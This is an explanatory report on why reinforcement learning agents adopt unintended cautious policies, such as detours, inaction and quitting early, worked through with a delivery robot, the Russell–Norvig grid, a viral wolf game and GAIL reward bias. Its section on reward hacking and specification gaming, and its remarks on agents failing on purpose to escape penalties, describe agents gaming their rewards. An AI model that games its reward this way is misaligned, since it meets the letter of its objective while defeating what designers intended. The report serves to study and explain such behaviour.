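# Unexpected conservative policies in reinforcement learning

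## Rewards, policies and the kinds of caution at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it high numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots, experimental driving software and language models. Sometimes the trained system is more cautious than its designers intended. A robot may take a long detour around a minor hazard or stand still until its time runs out, and a language model capable of varied writing may repeat its prompt. Such caution can come from the numbers the designer chose, from the learning process, or from the designer's mistaken idea of what good behaviour would look like.

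### A delivery robot and its numbers

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from a depot to a customer's door across an icy yard. Going straight across takes 4 steps, but the robot may slip and smash the parcel. A cleared path around the yard takes 12 steps and carries no risk. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each step it receives the state, which describes the robot's position, whether the parcel is still whole, and how many steps have gone by. It then picks an action, such as moving one square, waiting, or cancelling the trip. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends with a delivery, a smashed parcel, a cancellation, or a timeout after 20 steps.

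A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Sutton and Barto (2018) define it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each action, so the choice of action can be random. "Cross the yard" and "take the path" are two simple policies for the robot.

The reward function is the set of numbers the designer assigns to what happens at each step. Suppose the robot earns +10 for a delivery and −10 for a smashed parcel. These are terminal rewards, because they arrive when the episode ends in success or failure. Suppose the robot also loses 0.1 on every step, whether it moves or not. This is a time cost. A designer worried about the battery might instead subtract 0.1 only on steps when the robot moves, which is an action cost. A robot that waits out all 20 steps loses 2 under the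 time cost and nothing under the action cost. This report uses "step cost" for both when the difference doesn't matter. Sutton and Barto's examples include one of each type. A robot in a maze receives −1 for every step it spends there, and a robot arm receives a small penalty for jerky motion, which it never incurs at rest.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $T$ for the last step and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, it is

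$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, so a safe crossing returns 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and the path returns 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same trips return about 6.95 and 2.42, since a delivery on step 12 now counts for only 3.14 of its 10 points. A low discount factor therefore favours short trips even without a step penalty, and it also shrinks distant penalties.

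Designers add a time penalty for several reasons. One is that the reward function may otherwise give no advantage to speed. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes. Another reason is that a reward given only at the goal leaves an untrained agent with nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes runs on an extended version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent got a signal on every transition, and exploration was no longer the bottleneck. A time penalty also discourages detours. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial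 Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars, a constant penalty per step forces the policy to trade path length against safety.

Reward shaping means supplementing the rewards that measure the desired outcome with others that guide learning. A bonus for each square the robot moves closer to the door would be shaping, because the customer cares only about the parcel. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and confidently identified reward shaping in 13 of them, such as penalties for changing lanes. In one of the 13, the reward encouraged a racing car to stay near the centre of the track, and its designers conceded that this was part of why their cars missed the best lines. Some methods, such as potential-based shaping, guide learning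 without changing which policies are best, but none of the eight shaped reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined most closely came with such a guarantee.

The time penalty of 0.1 per step may reflect a measured loss if late parcels cost the shop money. But if the designer added it to get learning started, it may not be in sensible proportion to the 10 points for a delivery.

### The best policy and the learned one

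Ice makes the return uncertain, so we compare policies by expected return, the average return over many episodes. If the robot slips on 2 crossings in 100, always on the last step, and rewards are not discounted, crossing has an expected return of 0.98 × 9.6 + 0.02 × (−10.4) = 9.2, against 8.8 for the path. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so on these numbers the robot should cross.

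Training may produce a different policy. The agent does not know that the slip rate is 2 in 100; it sees only the slips that happen during training. If one of its first ten crossings ended in a smashed parcel, the average return from crossing so far is 7.6, and the path looks better. An agent that stops crossing at this point never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

Sutton and Barto remark that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. They give the example of backgammon, which has about 10<sup>20</sup> states and would have taken the fastest computers of the time thousands of years to solve exactly. In smaller environments, researchers can measure how far an agent's return falls below the optimum. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) plots the returns of PPO and DQN, two widely used learning algorithms, against the known optimal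 return in each environment.

A policy can also fall short by not being cautious enough. *Positive Safety Margins* reports preliminary runs in which hitting a pillar ended the episode. Without an extra reward term for obstacle avoidance, the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. The experimenters then let the arm pass through pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step.

### Four forms and three explanations

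A conservative policy is a policy that gives up results the designer wanted in order to avoid risk or effort. It takes four forms, and the delivery robot can show all of them:

| Form | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Detour | It takes the 12-step path when the designer wanted it to cross the yard. |
| Inaction | It waits at the depot until the timeout. |
| Early exit | It cancels the trip on the first step. |
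| Unused capacity | It has room for four parcels and carries one at a time. |

Real cases fit these categories less neatly. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes an inspection robot that, during training, often rotated in place until the episode timed out, although timing out incurred a penalty. Inaction is the closest fit, because the robot moved but got no nearer to its target. The language model in *RLNVR* (2025) left capacity unused. Its trainers penalized repetition, lack of diversity, empty responses and other faults separately, so one output could incur several penalties. The combined penalties overwhelmed positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model drifted into echoing its prompts and other familiar text. (The paper gives the initial maximum combined penalty as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another.) The trainers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance.

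The definition depends on what the designer wanted, so behaviour alone can't show whether a policy meets it. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go back to recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. For some settings of the probabilities, waiting is the best choice.

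Why, then, might the delivery robot take the path when its designer expected it to cross?

The reward function itself may favour the path. Suppose the ice is worse and the robot slips in 10 of every 100 crossings. Crossing now has an expected return of 7.6 and the path still has 8.8, so even a perfect learner takes the path. The routes tie at 4 slips in 100, so the indifference point, where the gamble and the sure option have the same expected return, is a 96% chance of success. The designer may still have good reason to object. If each step of delay really costs the shop 0.3, crossing is worth 6.8 and the path 6.4, and the robot takes the worse route because the designer set the time cost too low. *RLNVR* explains the echoing model in a similar way, attributing its behaviour to penalties that were too large relative to the rewards.

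Alternatively, the learner may have fallen short of the best policy. One example is the robot with 2 slips in 100 and an unlucky start. It should cross by the designer's own numbers, but it does not. Knox and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in driving. With a heavy penalty for collisions, an algorithm may correctly learn that its current driving is too poor to be worth the risk, and then get stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy would do better. The car stays stuck because it can't get the practice it needs to drive well without moving.

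The remaining possibility is that the designer's expectation was wrong. Suppose a penalty of 0.1 per step correctly reflects the harm of delay, but the designer tested the yard on a dry day and concluded that it was safe. The robot trained on ice, where 10 crossings in 100 fail, so it goes around. The designer would agree with that choice after seeing the figures. The policy then gives up nothing anyone should want, so "conservative" is the wrong word for it.

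These explanations call for different remedies, but the same trip round the yard fits all of them. Comparing the expected return of the designer's intended behaviour with that of the learned policy, under the reward function as written, narrows them down. If the intended behaviour has the higher return, the learner fell short. Otherwise, either the reward values or the designer's expectation is wrong. More training will not show which; someone has to decide how much delays and smashed parcels really matter. Published work often omits this comparison. Knox and colleagues found that, in most of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards, the researchers compared trained policies by some measure other than return. This made it hard to tell how much of the bad driving, such as frequent collisions, came from the reward function and how much from imperfect optimisation.

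### Reward hacking, and caution on purpose

A wider and better-known subject overlaps with this one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. "Reward hacking" means much the same, and its stock example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and ignores the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea formal. They compare a proxy, the reward function the agent trains on, with the true reward function, which captures what the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

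$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is expected return. Their illustration is a household robot. The owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards only the attic, so a robot that cleans the attic alone outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen.

The delivery robot whose proxy penalises delay too lightly meets this definition. Its proxy ranks the path above the crossing, 8.8 to 7.6, but the true reward ranks the crossing higher, 6.8 to 6.4. So some conservative policies are cases of reward hacking. Knowing that a policy is reward hacking doesn't tell us much about how bad it is, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic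 Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the policy an agent learns does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter test, under which optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under some base policy. By that test, taking the path is reward hacking if the robot replaced a hand-written controller that crossed the yard, but not if it replaced one that never left the depot.

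The term "reward hacking" does not apply when the learner failed to find a high-scoring policy. Reward hacking requires a high score on the proxy reward, and a robot that avoids a yard it should cross scores poorly on the reward its designer specified.

Some methods are cautious by design. The best known is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions out. Such an agent estimates the value of each action, meaning the expected return after taking it. The estimate can be far too high for actions that are rare or absent in the data, and training then steers the policy towards these overestimated actions. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy would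 choose and raises those of actions in the data. With enough weight on that term, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

"Conservative" here describes the value estimates. Conservative estimates can lead to much better behaviour, and Kumar and colleagues report that their method often reached two to five times the final return of earlier ones. But the designer has to choose the weight. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied a similar weight on three simulated control tasks. A large value could make training more stable, but it could also make the value estimates too pessimistic and limit the policy's performance. This effect was clearer on two running tasks than on a simple navigation task.

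## How a small step cost and a large final reward make caution the best policy

The delivery robot takes the 12-step path once the ice causes more than 4 slips in 100, because the penalty for a step is much smaller than the penalty for a smashed parcel. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates the same kind of choice with a small grid that can be solved exactly. University courses still teach this example.

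### A grid with two exits

The grid has three rows and four columns. One square is a wall and two are exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Entering either exit ends the episode. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of −0.04 for every move.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | exit, −1 |
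| Row 1 | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

The textbook names each square by column and then row, so (3,1) is the third square along the bottom.

The agent can try to go up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips at right angles to it 10% of the time each way. If it runs into the wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is and the step cost still applies. There is no discounting, so an agent that reaches the good exit after 10 moves has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

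Because the agent sometimes slips, it needs a policy that gives a move for every square it might end up in, rather than a fixed list of moves. The sequence up, up, right, right, right would take an agent that never slipped from the start to the good exit, but this agent completes it as planned with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

The numbers in the table are the values of the squares. The value of a square is the expected return from there onwards if the agent follows the best policy. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, which without discounting is

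$$U(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s')$$

Here $R(s)$ is the step reward, −0.04 in every ordinary square, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the agent from square $s$ to square $s'$. A program can find the values by setting them all to zero and applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Hahsler's program, published in *MDP*, took 58 rounds.

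### The detour from (3,1)

Suppose the agent stands on (3,1). The good exit is three moves away (up, up, right), but that route passes through (3,2), which is next to the bad exit. The agent could instead go left along the bottom, up the left side and across the top, which takes seven moves if nothing goes wrong.

To compare the two first moves, we weight the value of each square the agent might land on by the chance of landing there. Going left takes it to (2,1) with probability 0.8, and it may slip up to (3,2) or down into the edge:

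$$0.8 \times 0.655 + 0.1 \times 0.660 + 0.1 \times 0.611 = 0.6511$$

Going up takes it to (3,2) with probability 0.8, and it may slip left to (2,1) or right to (4,1):

$$0.8 \times 0.660 + 0.1 \times 0.655 + 0.1 \times 0.388 = 0.6323$$

Moving left has the higher sum, by less than half the step cost of 0.04. Both sums leave out that cost because it is the same for either move. The figures come from the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), where the grid is upside down, so "up" here is "down" there.

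Each sum covers one move and assumes the best play afterwards. We can also solve the equations for two complete policies, one that always goes left from (3,1) and one that always goes up. Going left takes 8.42 moves on average and ends in the bad exit 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.13 moves and 12.2% for going up. The detour roughly doubles the length of the trip, but it is still the better choice when the penalty is 0.04 per move.

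*Making Complex Decisions* calls the policy at (3,1) "conservative", meaning cautious, and attributes this to the step cost being small compared with the penalty for ending up in (4,2) by accident. If the step cost of 0.04 accurately reflects how much the designer wants to avoid each move, the detour gives up nothing the designer wanted.

### What happens when the step reward changes

The textbook keeps the exits at +1 and −1 and varies the reward for each step. The best policy changes a great deal:

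| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one. |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and accept the risk of falling into the bad one. |
| −0.04 | Take the detour from (3,1), but accept some risk when already beside the bad exit. |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means pushing into a wall. |
| Above 0 | Never leave. |

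These rows don't cover every step reward. The chapter mentions six more policies that are best for other step rewards and leaves finding them as an exercise. Slides for a Berkeley course on edX show the best policies at −0.01, −0.03, −0.4 and −2.0, one from each of the four kinds of policy with a negative step reward.

Two of the boundaries published in the third edition also seem to be slightly off. Solving the equations again gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278, while −0.0850 and −0.0221 match the published values. Hahsler's code follows what appears to be the fourth edition's version of the grid, where the move into an exit doesn't carry the 0.04 penalty. This makes every square worth 0.04 more, so the start is worth 0.745 instead of 0.705. It can't shift the boundaries between policies that eventually leave, because every completed trip has exactly one move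 into an exit.

When the step cost is high, lecture notes give different moves for the agent on (3,2), beside the bad exit. Gao's map for step rewards below −1.6284 shows it going up, towards the good exit, while the University of Waterloo's *Markov Decision Process* shows it going straight into the bad one. The second map is right once the step cost exceeds about 1.65. Stepping into the bad exit saves a little under one move on average but raises the chance of failure by 79 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only when the step cost is very high. On (4,1), directly below the bad exit, the agent stops working its way back and heads for the −1 at a lower step cost, about 0.45.

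With a positive step reward and no discounting, the agent's total reward grows without limit the longer it stays, so it avoids both exits, including the one its designer wanted it to reach. Discounting can make leaving worthwhile. A reward of $R$ on every step forever is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$, so 0.01 per step is worth 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, as much as the good exit, but only 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

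### Why the agent pushes into a wall

When the reward for each step is between −0.0221 and 0, the best policy makes the agent try to go left from (3,2), where the wall is on its left and the bad exit is on its right. The agent hits the wall and stays put 80% of the time, so someone watching would probably think it was stuck.

But pushing left is the only action on that square that can't end in the bad exit. If the agent slips sideways, it moves up to (3,3) or down to (3,1), and both are safe. Each attempt gets the agent off the square with probability 0.2, so leaving takes five attempts on average.

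Going up is much quicker, because the agent needs only 1.11 attempts on average to leave its square. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, sends the agent into the wall with probability 0.1 and drops it into the bad exit with probability 0.1. Hitting the wall leaves the agent where it was, so of the attempts that move it, one in nine ends in the bad exit.

An agent that pushes left from (3,2) has to wait at the wall, and half the time it then slips down to (3,1) and has to go the long way round. Pushing left takes an average of 11.34 moves and never ends in the bad exit, while going up takes an average of 2.33 moves and has a 12.3% chance of ending there. That chance is a little over one in nine because the agent sometimes slips back down from (3,3) and faces the risk again. The two actions tie at a step cost of 0.0274. At 0.04 the agent goes up, which Hahsler values at 0.7003, against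 0.6811 for pushing left. This is why Gao calls the best policy at −0.04 conservative, but not the most conservative.

At (4,1), the safe action is to push down into the bottom edge. The agent then leaves only by slipping left, which happens once in ten attempts. This is an even slower way to avoid a one-in-nine risk, so it stops being worthwhile at a lower step cost, 0.0221. The textbook's range of step costs for taking no risk therefore ends at that value.

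### How many steps a given risk is worth

All these choices follow one rule. Let $S$ be the terminal reward for success, $F$ the terminal reward for failure and $c$ the step cost. If a policy fails with probability $f$ and takes $n$ steps on average, its expected return without discounting is

$$(1-f)\,S + f\,F - c\,n = S - f\,(S - F) - c\,n$$

Now compare it with a more cautious policy that takes $d$ more steps on average and fails with a probability lower by $q$. The extra steps cost $c\,d$. The lower risk gains $q\,(S-F)$, because each failure avoided turns an $F$ into an $S$. The cautious policy is better when

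$$c\,d < q\,(S - F)$$

For the delivery robot, the path takes 8 more steps than the crossing, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and a delivery earns 20 more reward than a smashed parcel. The two sides are equal when $q$ is 0.8/20, or 4%, the slip rate at which the routes tied.

On the grid, the gap is 2. The next table applies the rule to the four squares where a higher step cost first makes the agent bolder. The extra moves and the falls avoided are for the whole trip from each square.

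| Square | Cautious action | Risky action | Extra moves | Falls avoided per 100 trips | Step cost at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | Push down into the edge | Go left | 10.03 | 11.1 | 0.0221 |
| (3,2) | Push left into the wall | Go up | 9.01 | 12.3 | 0.0274 |
| (3,1) | Go left, the long way | Go up | 4.29 | 9.6 | 0.0448 |
| (2,1) | Go left, back to the start | Go right | 2.86 | 12.2 | 0.0850 |

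For (3,1), the detour avoids 9.6 falls per 100 trips, a gain of 0.096 × 2 = 0.192 per trip, but takes 4.29 extra moves. It is therefore worthwhile only if the step cost is below 0.192 / 4.29 = 0.0448. The textbook's step cost is 0.04, so raising it by about an eighth would make the agent take the short route.

The cautious route's extra moves have to be averaged over all trips, including failed ones. A fall ends the episode and stops the step penalties, so the risky route's average length is slightly shorter than the trip taken by agents that reach the goal. If the penalty per step is large enough, stopping it early also gives the agent a reason to fail on purpose.

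A designer can use the rule to convert risk into extra steps. Removing one percentage point of risk justifies up to $0.01\,(S-F)/c$ extra steps, which is half a step on the grid and two steps for the delivery robot. If the true cost of a step of delay to the shop is 0.3, as in the earlier example, the robot's limit should be two thirds of a step per percentage point, so it accepts up to three times as much delay as the shop would like.

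The rule assumes that rewards are not discounted and that every episode ends in success or failure. A timeout adds a third outcome, which needs its own term.

### Why a small step cost buys little speed

*Making Complex Decisions* presents the −0.04 as an incentive to reach the good exit quickly. Hasegawa-Johnson, in *Markov Decision Processes*, a lecture that uses the same grid, calls it a "loitering penalty". Both descriptions suggest that a higher penalty will produce a faster agent. From the start square, it barely does:

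| Step cost | Average moves from the start | Trips ending in the bad exit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.0274 | 7.68 | none |
| 0.0274 to 0.0850 | 6.68 | 1.4% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 6.36 | 2.7% |

Raising the step cost from 0.03 to 0.4, a more than thirteenfold increase, would shorten trips by about a third of a move on average and double the failure rate. Some of that shortening would come from falls, which end trips early.

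The agent has little time to save. The shortest route from the start takes five moves, which require a little over six attempts on average when each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The agent already goes up the left side, which is as short as the route along the bottom and safer. A step cost can change which squares the agent passes through, but not how reliably it moves.

Raising the step cost can save more moves when the agent starts from (3,1), but the saving comes all at once. Between step costs of 0.0274 and 0.0448, the best policy stays the same and takes an average of 8.42 moves. A designer who raises the step cost from 0.03 to 0.04 sees lower returns and no change in behaviour. Just past 0.0448, the average drops to 4.13 moves and the failure rate rises from 2.6% to 12.2%. A designer who tests only a few small values could easily conclude that the step cost has no effect on behaviour.

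Even a very small step cost is useful because it breaks ties. Without it, all the policies that are sure to end in the good exit would be equally good, as in Sutton and Barto's maze. With it, the fastest of them is best. But when the step cost is tiny, the agent considers speed only among policies that carry no risk, and on this grid the fastest of those pushes into walls. A designer who adds a tiny penalty to encourage speed therefore encourages it only where it adds no risk.

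A deadline can make an agent take a risk that a small step cost doesn't. In the textbook's example, an agent on (3,1) has only three moves left. It must go up at once to have any chance of reaching the good exit, and all three moves go as intended with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup>, about 51%. With 100 moves left, it has plenty of time for the safe route, even though the step reward is −0.04 in both cases. The agent has to know how much time remains, because the best action on the same square now depends on it.

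### Only the ratio counts

If the designer multiplies every reward on the grid by 100, the exits become +100 and −100 and each move has a reward of −4. Every expected return scales by the same factor, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. Scaling also makes no difference in a quiz-show example of Hasegawa-Johnson's. A contestant who has won $11,100 can stop, or try a question with a one in ten chance of bringing the total to $61,100. A wrong answer loses everything. The gamble is worth $6,110 on average, so the contestant should stop. The two choices would be equally good at a success probability of about 18%, whether the prizes were in dollars or cents.

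Whether a step cost of 0.04 is small depends on the terminal rewards. On the grid, it is 2% of the difference between the exits' rewards. In the delivery robot's reward function, the step cost is 0.5% of the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

A larger reward for success widens the gap just as much as a larger penalty for failure does, and it makes the agent more cautious because a fall then forfeits more. Suppose a designer finds the agent on the grid too hesitant and raises the good exit from +1 to +3 to encourage bolder moves. The gap grows from 2 to 4, and every tie point in the table of four squares doubles. The lowest rises from 0.0221 to 0.0443, which is above the step cost of 0.04, so the agent now takes no risks at all and pushes into walls.

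The delivery robot would react the same way. If it slips 3 times in 100 and earns +10 for a delivery, it crosses the yard. If the delivery reward rises to +30, the routes are equally good at 2 slips in 100, so the robot, which still slips 3 times in 100, takes the path.

Lowering the penalty for failure has the opposite effect. If the bad exit on the grid is worth 0 and the good one is still worth +1, the gap between them is 1 and the tie points halve. A step cost of 0.04 is now enough to make the agent take the shortcut from (3,1), though on (2,1) it still turns back towards the start. An agent that starts on (3,1) now takes about half as many moves, even though the step cost hasn't changed.

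## Why an agent may do nothing or end the episode early

On the textbook grid, the agent can avoid further step penalties only by leaving through one of the two exits. Many tasks give the agent more options. A robot can usually stand still, and some agents can end the episode at any time by cancelling the task or crashing. Whether an agent learns to do one of these instead of the task depends largely on whether the designer penalizes time or action.

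### Standing still and leaving

Suppose snow has closed the cleared path, so the delivery robot must cross the ice or not deliver at all. The ice is bad, and the robot slips on 50 crossings in 100, always on the last of the 4 steps. Crossing has an expected return of 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × (−10.4) = −0.4. This is the same for both kinds of step cost, because the robot moves on every step of the crossing. The alternatives are not the same:

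| What the robot does | Return with a time cost of 0.1 | Return with an action cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the ice | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wait at the depot until the timeout | −2 | 0 |
| Cancel on the first step | −0.1 | 0 |

With the action penalty, doing nothing has a return of 0, which is better than any plan with a negative expected return, so the robot stays at the depot. With the time penalty, waiting is the worst of the three options, and the robot cancels at once.

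If the designer removes the cancel option, the robot with the action cost still stays where it is. The robot with the time cost now crosses the ice, because crossing has an expected return of −0.4, compared with −2 for staying. It would cross at any slip rate below 58 in 100, whereas the robot with the action cost would cross only below 48 in 100. So a time cost can make an agent take more risks or make it quit, depending on whether it has a way to end the episode early.

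In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each move lost the agent 1 point, standing still lost it nothing, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that could tell how much time remained learned to go to the closest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it was. Staying still is the best policy when no goal can be reached, because moving would only lose points, though an observer might mistake it for a failure to learn.

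### Discounting shortens the agent's reach

A penalty for each action also limits how far an agent will go for a reward, and discounting shortens that distance. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, each move has a penalty of 1, standing still gives a reward of 0, and the route has no risks. Without discounting, the total reward for going to a goal $n$ moves away is $100 - n$, so the agent should set off for any goal less than 100 moves away.

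With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return of the trip is

$$\gamma^{\,n-1}\cdot 100 \;-\; \left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{\,n-1}\right) \;=\; 100\,\gamma^{\,n-1} - \frac{1-\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 69$ moves, the discounted goal reward is about 50.5 and the discounted move penalties total about 50.0, so the trip is barely worth making. At 70 moves the return is negative, and the best policy is to stay put. Discounting shrinks the reward more than the penalties because the whole reward comes at the end, after most of the penalties.

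| Discount factor | Longest trip worth making |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 moves (at 100 the agent is indifferent) |
| 0.999 | 95 moves |
| 0.99 | 69 moves |
| 0.95 | 35 moves |
| 0.9 | 23 moves |

Designers often choose the discount factor to make learning stable and may not consider how it affects the distance an agent will travel for a reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that ignores a goal 80 moves away can look lazy or badly trained, though its behaviour follows from its discount factor and rewards.

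Uncertainty about the reward further reduces the distance worth travelling. If the goal is 30 moves away and the agent learns only on arrival whether the reward is there, then without discounting the trip is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 30%. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold rises to about 35%.

A time penalty of 1 per step has no such limit. An agent that stands still forever receives the penalty at every step, for a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. A trip to a goal 200 moves away has a return of about −73, which is better than −100, so the agent goes to the goal. With an action penalty, the same agent would stand still for a return of 0.

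The best choice changes again if the agent can stop the step penalties another way. An agent 200 moves from the goal and one move from a pit with a reward of −50 should jump into the pit, because its return would be −51, compared with −73 for going to the goal.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

A case of this kind, from a game in which wolves hunt sheep, went viral in China. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, a wolf received +10 for catching a sheep and −1 for running into a rock, and it lost 0.1 for every second it had not caught a sheep. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the program steering the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to end the wolf's life by running it into a rock, because this lost fewer points than a failed chase.

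To see when the wolf is better off with the rock, take a simple version of the game with one sheep, a rock right beside the wolf, and a time limit of $T$ seconds. ChinAI doesn't report the game's time limit, so $T$ stays a variable here. Running into the rock at once gives −1. A failed chase costs $0.1\,T$. If the wolf catches the sheep with probability $p$, and catches happen at the last moment, a chase has an expected return of $10p - 0.1\,T$. The two options are equally good when

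$$10p - 0.1\,T = -1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = \frac{T - 10}{100}$$

Below the indifference point $p^*$, the rock is better. For a time limit of 20 seconds, it is 10%.

A wolf that catches its sheep earlier saves some of the time cost. If catches come at second $t$ on average, the indifference point is

$$p^* = \frac{0.1\,T - 1}{10 + 0.1\,(T - t)}$$

| Time limit | Cost of a failed chase | Indifference point if catches come at the last moment | Indifference point if catches come halfway through |
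|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 50% | 38% |
| 110 seconds | 11 | 100% | 65% |

With a time limit under 10 seconds, even a hopeless chase is penalized less than hitting the rock. Above that, if catches come at the last moment, each extra second adds one percentage point to the chance of a catch the wolf needs for chasing to be as good as hitting the rock. Giving a clumsy wolf more time to catch its sheep may therefore make the rock more attractive, unless the extra time improves its chances by at least as much.

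The wolf can also chase for a while and then give up. A catch is worth 11 more than the rock, so chasing for one more second before going to the rock raises the expected reward if the chance of a catch in that second is above 0.1/11, or about 0.9%. A wolf that has barely learned to steer could easily have a lower chance than that.

In a video about the game, one of its designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too few training iterations. When the team trained the wolf for longer, its performance improved, and it eventually learned to catch sheep.

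This explanation is plausible because the rock is the better choice for a wolf that almost never catches anything, while a wolf that catches a sheep in five seconds gets 9.5. If the rock had been the best choice even for a skilled wolf, more training under the same rewards should have strengthened the habit. But ChinAI's account is second-hand and gives no catch rates, so we can't check whether the wolf's catch rate was below the indifference point after 20,000 iterations.

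Some Chinese commentators blamed the rewards instead, which was also reasonable. If the penalty for hitting the rock had been at least 2 points, the total time penalty for a 20-second round, no wolf would have gained by running into it, however badly it hunted. Many others saw their own burnout in the wolf. The game would probably have been less famous if it had penalized actions instead of time, because a discouraged wolf could then have avoided all penalties by lying down.

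### Rewards that are all positive or all negative

The wolf's designers chose their time penalty, but in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, the reward function can end up with a penalty or bonus for time that no one intended.

In the method known as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, a second program called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent gets a higher reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are common:

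$$r = -\log(1 - D) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = \log D$$

The rewards $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$ both increase with $D$, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. When the discriminator can't tell the agent's behavior from the expert's and $D$ is 0.5, the first gives about +0.3 per step and the second about −0.3, using base-10 logarithms.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that adversarial imitation learning algorithms assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. If rewards are positive, ending the episode means losing further reward, so the agent has a reason to stay alive and put off finishing. If rewards are negative, continuing is worse than receiving zero, so the agent has a reason to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls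 the first tendency survival bias and the second termination bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has only two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward move almost no reward, since the expert never makes it, but it doesn't take anything away either. The move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.301 each time and the move to the goal about 0.477. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

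$$\text{expert: } 0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 \approx 0.77$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.301 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.301 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 \approx 1.06$$

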